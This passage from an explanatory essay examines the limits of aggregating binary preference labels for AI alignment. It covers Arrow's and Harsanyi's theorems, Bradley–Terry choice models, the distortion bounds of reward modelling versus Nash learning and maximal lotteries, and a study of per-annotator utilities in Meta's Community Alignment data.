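| Voter 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

B comes first, although two of the three voters prefer A to B, because voter 2's preference for B over A is much stronger than the others' preferences for A over B. But if we multiply voter 3's values by ten, C wins with a total of 10.3. We can't tell from voter 3's choices which scale is right. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds when strengths of preference can be compared only within a person.

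Wojtowicz and colleagues justify weighted sums with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If a social preference obeys the usual axioms for choice under risk, and ranks two options equally whenever every individual is indifferent between them, it must be representable as a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't specify what the weights should be.

Binary labels don't provide comparable strengths. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person with a stronger preference chooses more consistently, so consistency is some evidence of strength, but pooling labels across people hides it. If everyone is indifferent between A and B, the pooled share is 50 per cent. The share is also 50 per cent if a tenth of annotators value A 10 points more than B and the rest value B 0.22 points more than A, although annotators in this second case value A 0.80 points more on average. If each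 person labels this pair only once, collecting more labels on it can't distinguish the two cases.

### How much average utility the labels can secure

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this missing information can cost. Each person values each response between 0 and 1, and chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−η(u(A) − u(B))))

where u is the person's utility and η measures how consistently people choose. The distortion of a method is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect.

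With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

This is 2.5 for η = 5, at which a person with the strongest possible preference picks the better response 99.3 per cent of the time. So in the worst case, even the best method achieves only about 40 per cent of the possible average utility, however many people give feedback.

The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. About 2.5 per cent of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value it at 0 and all others at 0.01. The special response has an average utility of 0.025, about 2.5 times that of any other. But every pooled share is one half, so the shares don't distinguish the responses, and a method can find the special one only by luck.

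More comparisons per person could in principle reveal the minority. But Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to any method that gives no more than an equal chance of being chosen to a response that loses every majority contest. They adjust the example so that the special response narrowly loses to all the others. Maximising average utility would then require choosing that response, and few voting rules select a response that loses every comparison.

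Maximal lotteries achieve exactly the lowest possible distortion. Ordinary reward modelling, which ranks by Borda count, does worse. For η = 5, its distortion is above 2.5 and at most 6.4 if there is no limit on how far the chatbot may move from its starting point.

With such a limit, Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best chatbot within the limit, but the distortion of reward modelling can grow exponentially with η. The example behind this result has a large majority and a tiny minority. With η at 10 and a minority of one person in 5,000, the utilities are:

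| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly all the labels compare A or B with C. B beats C 0.025 per cent of the time, thanks to the minority, and A beats C 0.022 per cent of the time, so B gets the higher score if labels comparing A with B are rare enough. The original chatbot almost never answers C, and the limit stops it from learning to, which leaves only A and B. Training therefore favours B, even though its average utility is 500 times lower than A's. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between A and B, in which 73 per cent prefer A. It needs enough labels on that rare pair, and its guarantee weakens with limited data when some responses seldom appear.

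Collecting more data from each person could recover some of the missing information. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the mix of preference types in a population, while one isn't. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is.

Wojtowicz and colleagues instead estimated utilities for each of 2,387 annotators in Meta's Community Alignment data. They compared a chatbot that maximised average utility with one that followed ordinary training and one that imitated a random dictatorship. All three left some annotators worse off than a random choice between the responses would have. Setting a minimum utility for each person limited these losses but lowered average utility.

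Such estimates still depend on an assumption about scale. In a Bradley–Terry model, stronger preferences and more careful labelling look the same, because both make choices more consistent. A careful annotator will seem to have stronger preferences than a hurried one who feels the same, and will count for more in the average.
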